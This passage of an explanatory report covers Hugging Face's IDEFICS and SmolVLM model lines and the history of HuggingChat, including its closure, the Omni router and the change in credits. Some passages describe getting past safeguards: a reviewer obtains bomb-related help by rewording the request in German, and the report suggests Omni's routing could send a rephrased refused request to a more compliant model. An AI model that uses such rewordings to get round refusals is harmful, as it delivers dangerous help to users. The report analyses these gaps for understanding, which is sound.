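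The averages alone would not have shown this. The card does not identify the groups that fared worse, and the numbers depend heavily on the prompt. The large base model's accuracy on race fell to 36.5 per cent when the prompt included 32 examples, according to figures that team member VictorSanh removed from a draft of the card in *update_vic_2*. Accuracy at guessing race is also only an indirect sign of how a model treats people in other tasks.

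### From Idefics2 to SmolVLM

Businesses could do little with the original IDEFICS. Hugging Face chose the permissive MIT licence for the parameters it had trained, but these work only with LLaMA, which Meta had licensed for non-commercial research. Anyone who wanted to use the whole model had to apply to Meta.

Idefics2, released in April 2024, removed this restriction because all its parts carried the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. It combined Mistral 7B, the base model that H4 had used for Zephyr, with a newer vision encoder from Google. It had 8 billion parameters, a tenth as many as the largest IDEFICS, but scored much higher. Hugging Face's *Introducing Idefics2* (2024) reports 81.2 per cent on VQAv2, compared with 68.8 for the old 80-billion-parameter instruct model. On TextVQA, which requires reading text in images, the scores were 73.0 and 39.3.

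Much of the improvement came from better components. *What matters when building vision-language models?* (Laurençon, Tronchon and colleagues, 2024) reports tests in which the researchers swapped components one at a time. Replacing a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA with Mistral 7B raised the average score on four tests from 62.5 to 67.6, and replacing the vision encoder added 3.3 points in a separate comparison. They also compared the architecture copied from Flamingo, which uses cross-attention blocks, with a simpler one that places the image vectors directly in the sequence of text tokens. With the original language model and vision encoder frozen, cross-attention scored 66.7 and the simpler design 60.3. When the researchers also adapted those networks through a small set of added parameters, the simpler design scored 69.5 and cross-attention 67.3. Cross-attention had therefore suited the first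 team's decision to freeze the original networks, and Idefics2 dropped both cross-attention and the freezing.

Idefics2 kept the resampler, which cut each image from 729 vectors to 64. In these experiments, the reduction raised the average score by 8.5 points and saved computation. For tasks that involve reading small text, Idefics2 can split an image into four parts and process them along with the original, using 320 vectors in total.

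In January 2024 the team also removed images whose creators had opted out since the first check. It filtered the image-text pairs with a pornography classifier set to catch as much as possible, which removed 7 per cent of the samples. It had made the opposite trade-off for OBELICS. The appendix to *What matters when building vision-language models?* describes a red-teaming exercise that tried to elicit inaccurate, biased and offensive responses from the chat version. The researchers note that images give attackers a new way to deliver malicious prompts, a risk that text-only models such as Zephyr do not face.

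Idefics3 followed in August 2024, also with 8 billion parameters. *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (2024) reports a significant improvement in understanding documents, due largely to a new training dataset called Docmatix.

After that, Hugging Face focused on much smaller models. SmolVLM, released in November 2024, had 2 billion parameters and closely followed the architecture of an earlier Hugging Face model, according to The Letter Two's *Hugging Face Introduces SmolVLM, a 2B Model for Multimodal AI* (2024). Versions with 500 million and 256 million parameters followed in January 2025, and the smaller could run on an ordinary laptop, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face open-sources world’s smallest vision language model* (2025). Dataconomy (2025) reported that the 500-million-parameter model achieved 90 per cent of the performance of a 2.2-billion-parameter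 one on key benchmarks. SmolVLM2 added video, and Hugging Face built an iPhone app, HuggingSnap, to demonstrate the model.

This family also includes a model trained on preferences, a DPO variant of SmolVLM, but few people used it. In July 2026, Hugging Face showed about 22,600 recent downloads for SmolVLM's instruct version and 17 for the DPO variant. In April 2026, the newest entry in the company's list of SmolVLM collections was SmolVLM2.

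The older models are now used mainly in research. *Multimodal Adaptive Retrieval Augmented Generation through Internal Representation Learning* (2026) still used Idefics2 and Idefics3 in its experiments, and the original 9-billion-parameter instruct model had about 2,100 downloads in a month in the summer of 2026. Other developers now offer better options for people who want to run a capable open model on their own hardware. *Hill-climbing Inkling 2 Mini inference on one RTX PRO 6000* (Rogge, 2026), a November post on Hugging Face's own blog about making Inkling 2 Mini run faster, described it as the new state of the art among smaller open models. The model accepts images as well as text and uses 3 billion of its roughly 26 billion parameters for each token.

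## What was HuggingChat for, and why did it close and return?

Unlike Zephyr and IDEFICS, which are models, HuggingChat is an interface. VentureBeat (2023) had to correct its report on the site's launch on 25 April 2023, which had credited Hugging Face with releasing the model behind it. Hugging Face only hosted that model, which came from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project of the nonprofit LAION.

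OpenAssistant started in December 2022 as an open competitor to ChatGPT. Its volunteers wrote conversations, playing both user and assistant, and rated one another's messages. By April 2023 they had produced about 161,000 messages in 35 languages and about 461,000 ratings. Such ratings are used for RLHF, but the model on HuggingChat, a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, had only been instruction-tuned, according to The Decoder's *HuggingChat is an open-source alternative to ChatGPT*. LAION declared the project finished in October 2023, the same month Hugging Face released Zephyr, which was trained using ratings from GPT-4.

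### An open alternative to ChatGPT

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, gave four reasons for wanting open-source alternatives to ChatGPT: transparency, inclusivity, accountability and distribution of power. The first version of HuggingChat met these aims only in part. Anyone could read and copy the website's code, but the model, from OpenAssistant, was covered by the same non-commercial LLaMA licence that later limited the first IDEFICS. OpenAssistant tried to respect the licence by scrambling the model's published parameters, combining them bitwise with Meta's so that only someone who already had LLaMA could recover them. Peter van der Putten, director of the AI lab at the software company Pega, objected that this did not satisfy Meta's terms and that businesses could not use the result.

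Early reviewers found the service promising but unreliable. Rudra (2023), in *HuggingChat is the First Open Source ChatGPT Alternative That Anyone Can Use*, reported frequent "too much traffic" errors and conversations that vanished when the browser restarted. The Decoder judged the chatbot roughly on par with GPT-3.5 Turbo, based on a quick trial without a benchmark.

The same reviewer also tried some harmful requests. In English, the chatbot declined to help build a bomb. In German, it called the question "How do you build a bomb?" morally unacceptable, but agreed to help when asked "Can you help me build a bomb?" It advised finding an inconspicuous container and consulting an expert. This was a poor answer under either meaning of "aligned", since the model neither refused nor gave useful advice. A handful of prompts can't establish a refusal rate, but these show that the refusals depended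 on language and wording. That would be unsurprising if the model had learned to refuse by imitating examples, especially if few of them were in German.

### How the service worked

The website runs on chat-ui, an open-source program that shows the conversation, stores it in a database and sends it to whatever server is running the chosen model. Other people can install chat-ui and connect it to a different service, or to a model on their own computer. The server uses separate software to load the model onto chips and divide their capacity among many users' requests. Hugging Face's software for this is called text-generation-inference.

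Posting as julien-c, in *[ANNOUNCEMENT] HuggingChat is closing for now*, Hugging Face co-founder Julien Chaumond described HuggingChat as a testbed for making models run efficiently. He said this work led the company to create text-generation-inference and then to contribute to rival open-source programs such as vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp. However, Rudra found HuggingChat already running on text-generation-inference two days after launch, so the public service could have shaped the software but not created it.

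Hugging Face soon replaced the single OpenAssistant model with a choice of models, and over the next two years it added Meta's Llama models, Microsoft's Phi-4, Google's Gemma and the Chinese Qwen and DeepSeek families, often as they came out. It also added Assistants, which let a user combine a model, a standing instruction and some tools, and share the result as a link. Another addition, HuggingChat Tools, let a model use Spaces, the small applications that people publish on Hugging Face, during a conversation. Jim Fan, an AI scientist at Nvidia, had urged something similar when HuggingChat launched, tweeting that the next step must be "HuggingChat Apps" and that Hugging Face could become the Android app store of AI.

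### Who answers for a hosted model?

Hugging Face changed its policy on users' conversations more than once. At launch, HuggingChat had no user accounts, and the company said it stored no chats. By July 2023 users had to sign in, and according to Hugging Face's *Privacy* (2023), the company might share their conversations with the makers of the model they were using, to improve it, unless they opted out. In April 2024 the company reversed this policy, promising in *Privacy update* (2024) not to share conversations with anyone, "including model authors", for research, training or any other purpose. Deleting a conversation was permanent, according to a reply in *How private is HuggingChat?*, a thread on the company's site.

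The 2023 policy also called model authors the "custodians" of data collected through their models, even when Hugging Face hosted the models. This made them responsible for the data but left open who was responsible for what a model wrote. Delangue had said at launch that the team was working quickly on "safety mechanisms" and the interface. The safety of the replies must have depended a good deal on each model's own training. The refusals that The Decoder saw probably came from OpenAssistant, whose documentation included examples of dangerous requests and the warnings they should trigger.

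Hugging Face made one decision that affected safety when it chose which models to offer. Open models of similar ability can differ widely in what they refuse, as Zephyr's lack of safety training showed, so each model added to HuggingChat changed what users could obtain there.

### Closure

Hugging Face closed HuggingChat in July 2025, after 27 months. Chaumond wrote that the company had wanted to show that an open-source alternative to ChatGPT was possible, at a time when such a service was still hard to deploy. He added that the app had always been free and experimental, and that the company was closing it to make room for something "more integrated with the HF ecosystem". He recommended other chat interfaces and promised to maintain chat-ui.

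Users could export their conversations as a Zip file. A Hugging Face employee in his last week was still building the export page when the announcement went up. Some people found out too late. One asked how to recover chats they had used for studying, and another user replied that Hugging Face had apparently deleted all the data after two weeks.

Three months later, Hugging Face staff gave a further reason. Replying to users who complained about the new version's limits, they said the old one had been "hammered by abuse that nearly broke the service". Chaumond's announcement had mentioned neither abuse nor cost. The two explanations are compatible, because a service that bills each account for what it uses is both more integrated with the company's other products and harder to abuse.

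### Omni and its router

HuggingChat returned in October 2025 as HuggingChat Omni. Users could still pick a model by hand, but the default was now an automatic choice, made afresh for every message. Victor Mustar of Hugging Face, posting as victor, in *[NEW] HuggingChat Omni*, gave these examples:

| Request | Route | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Help deciding between two job offers | Decision support | DeepSeek-R1 |
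| Code for an image carousel | Code generation | Qwen3-Coder 480B |
| A mystery story set in a lighthouse | Creative writing | Kimi K2 |
| Translation of a sentence into French | Translation | Command A Translate |

Arch-Router-1.5B, a small language model from the company Katanemo, sorted the requests. Hugging Face wrote a list of routes, each with a description of the requests it covered, a preferred model and some substitutes. The router used the latest turns of the conversation to select the route whose description fitted best. Chat-ui then sent the conversation to that route's preferred model, or to a substitute if the first one failed.

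Omni probably drew on a much shorter list than the more than 100 models described in The Decoder's *Hugging Face launches Omni Chat, an AI router for open source models*. The site had that many models, but the router only selected a route, and people at Hugging Face had already assigned models to each route.

With routing, the safety training that applied could change within a conversation. Two messages could go to models from different companies, trained to refuse different requests, and the second model would receive the first one's answer as context. Omni routed messages by subject rather than risk, so a user who met a refusal and rephrased the request as a short story might have reached a different model that was more likely to comply. No published test shows whether or how often this happened. Omni displayed the model's name while it was answering, so users could find out whose training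 they were relying on, but only after sending a message.

One user asked in the announcement thread which model was best for "uncensored stuff" and suggested models from the Canadian company Cohere. Another user tried a Cohere model and got a refusal.

Hugging Face has since simplified the mechanism. An older version of *Chat UI*, its guide to the program, describes the router as still in use. The later *LLM Router*, also from Hugging Face, describes three fixed rules and no router model. A message with an image goes to a model that can read images. If the user has connected an outside tool, the message goes to a model that can operate tools. Everything else goes to a single default model, which in the sample settings is Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The live site may use other settings, but if it follows these rules, most text conversations now stay with one model unless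 that model fails. That makes Omni less sophisticated than its launch suggested but much easier to reason about, because the default model's safety training is usually the one that matters.

### Credits and limits

The old HuggingChat was free, but Omni deducts the cost of each message from the account's inference credits, which Hugging Face users spend on running models. A free account gets $0.10 of credit a month, and a PRO subscription, which costs $9 a month, includes $2. At launch, only PRO users could buy more credit when theirs ran out.

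The number of requests the free credit covers depends on the model and the length of the text. Hugging Face staff gave the example of 1,840 requests to a large Qwen model for $0.65, and at that rate $0.10 would cover about 280. But several users reported running out within an afternoon, and one "in seconds". Long conversations cost more because the model processes the earlier messages again with each new one. One user in the thread described a regular prompt of almost 20,000 words.

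The reaction was mostly negative. Users missed Assistants, web search, control over settings such as temperature (how random the model's word choices are), and their old conversations, which Hugging Face could not restore. Several asked for a daily allowance instead of a monthly one, so they would not be locked out for weeks. One wrote that the old service had been "like charity work" and left with thanks. Others found the new version faster and more stable, and thought the subscription was good value.

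TechRadar's July 2026 *HuggingChat AI review* was more favorable than earlier reviews. It called HuggingChat the most accessible way to try open models for free, with more than 120 available, but found it better suited to research than to daily use and noticeably slow at busy times. The review is less reliable on other points. It says the free tier has no usage caps, which contradicts the credit system, and most of the models it names date from 2024. It also lists custom Assistants, which Omni lacked at launch, so parts of it may describe the old service.

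### Outside providers and OpenRouter

Omni changed who runs the models as well as who pays. HuggingChat now reaches them through Inference Providers, a Hugging Face service that passes requests to outside companies, according to the September version of Hugging Face's *Privacy* (2025). The February version still included the 2024 promise. After the relaunch, staff told users that privacy would depend on the provider handling their messages, and that they could block any provider they did not trust.

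On 16 November 2026 Hugging Face began sending all language-model requests made to Inference Providers through OpenRouter, a company that distributes requests among more than 80 providers (Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues, 2026, *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces*). OpenRouter compares providers' current price, speed and reliability for each call and tries another provider if the first one fails. HuggingChat gets its models through Inference Providers, so the change very probably covers it. OpenRouter measured 46 per cent fewer capacity errors with the new system and a 16.9 per cent shorter wait for the first token, which should help with the slowness that TechRadar noticed.

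OpenRouter chooses the company that runs a model, while Omni chooses the model itself, so the switch should not affect whose safety training a user gets. It does add another company between the user and the model. Users can still turn off individual providers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that developers will keep their choice of provider once Nvidia owns Hugging Face (Yildirim, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Says Hugging Face Will 'Remain an Open Platform'*).
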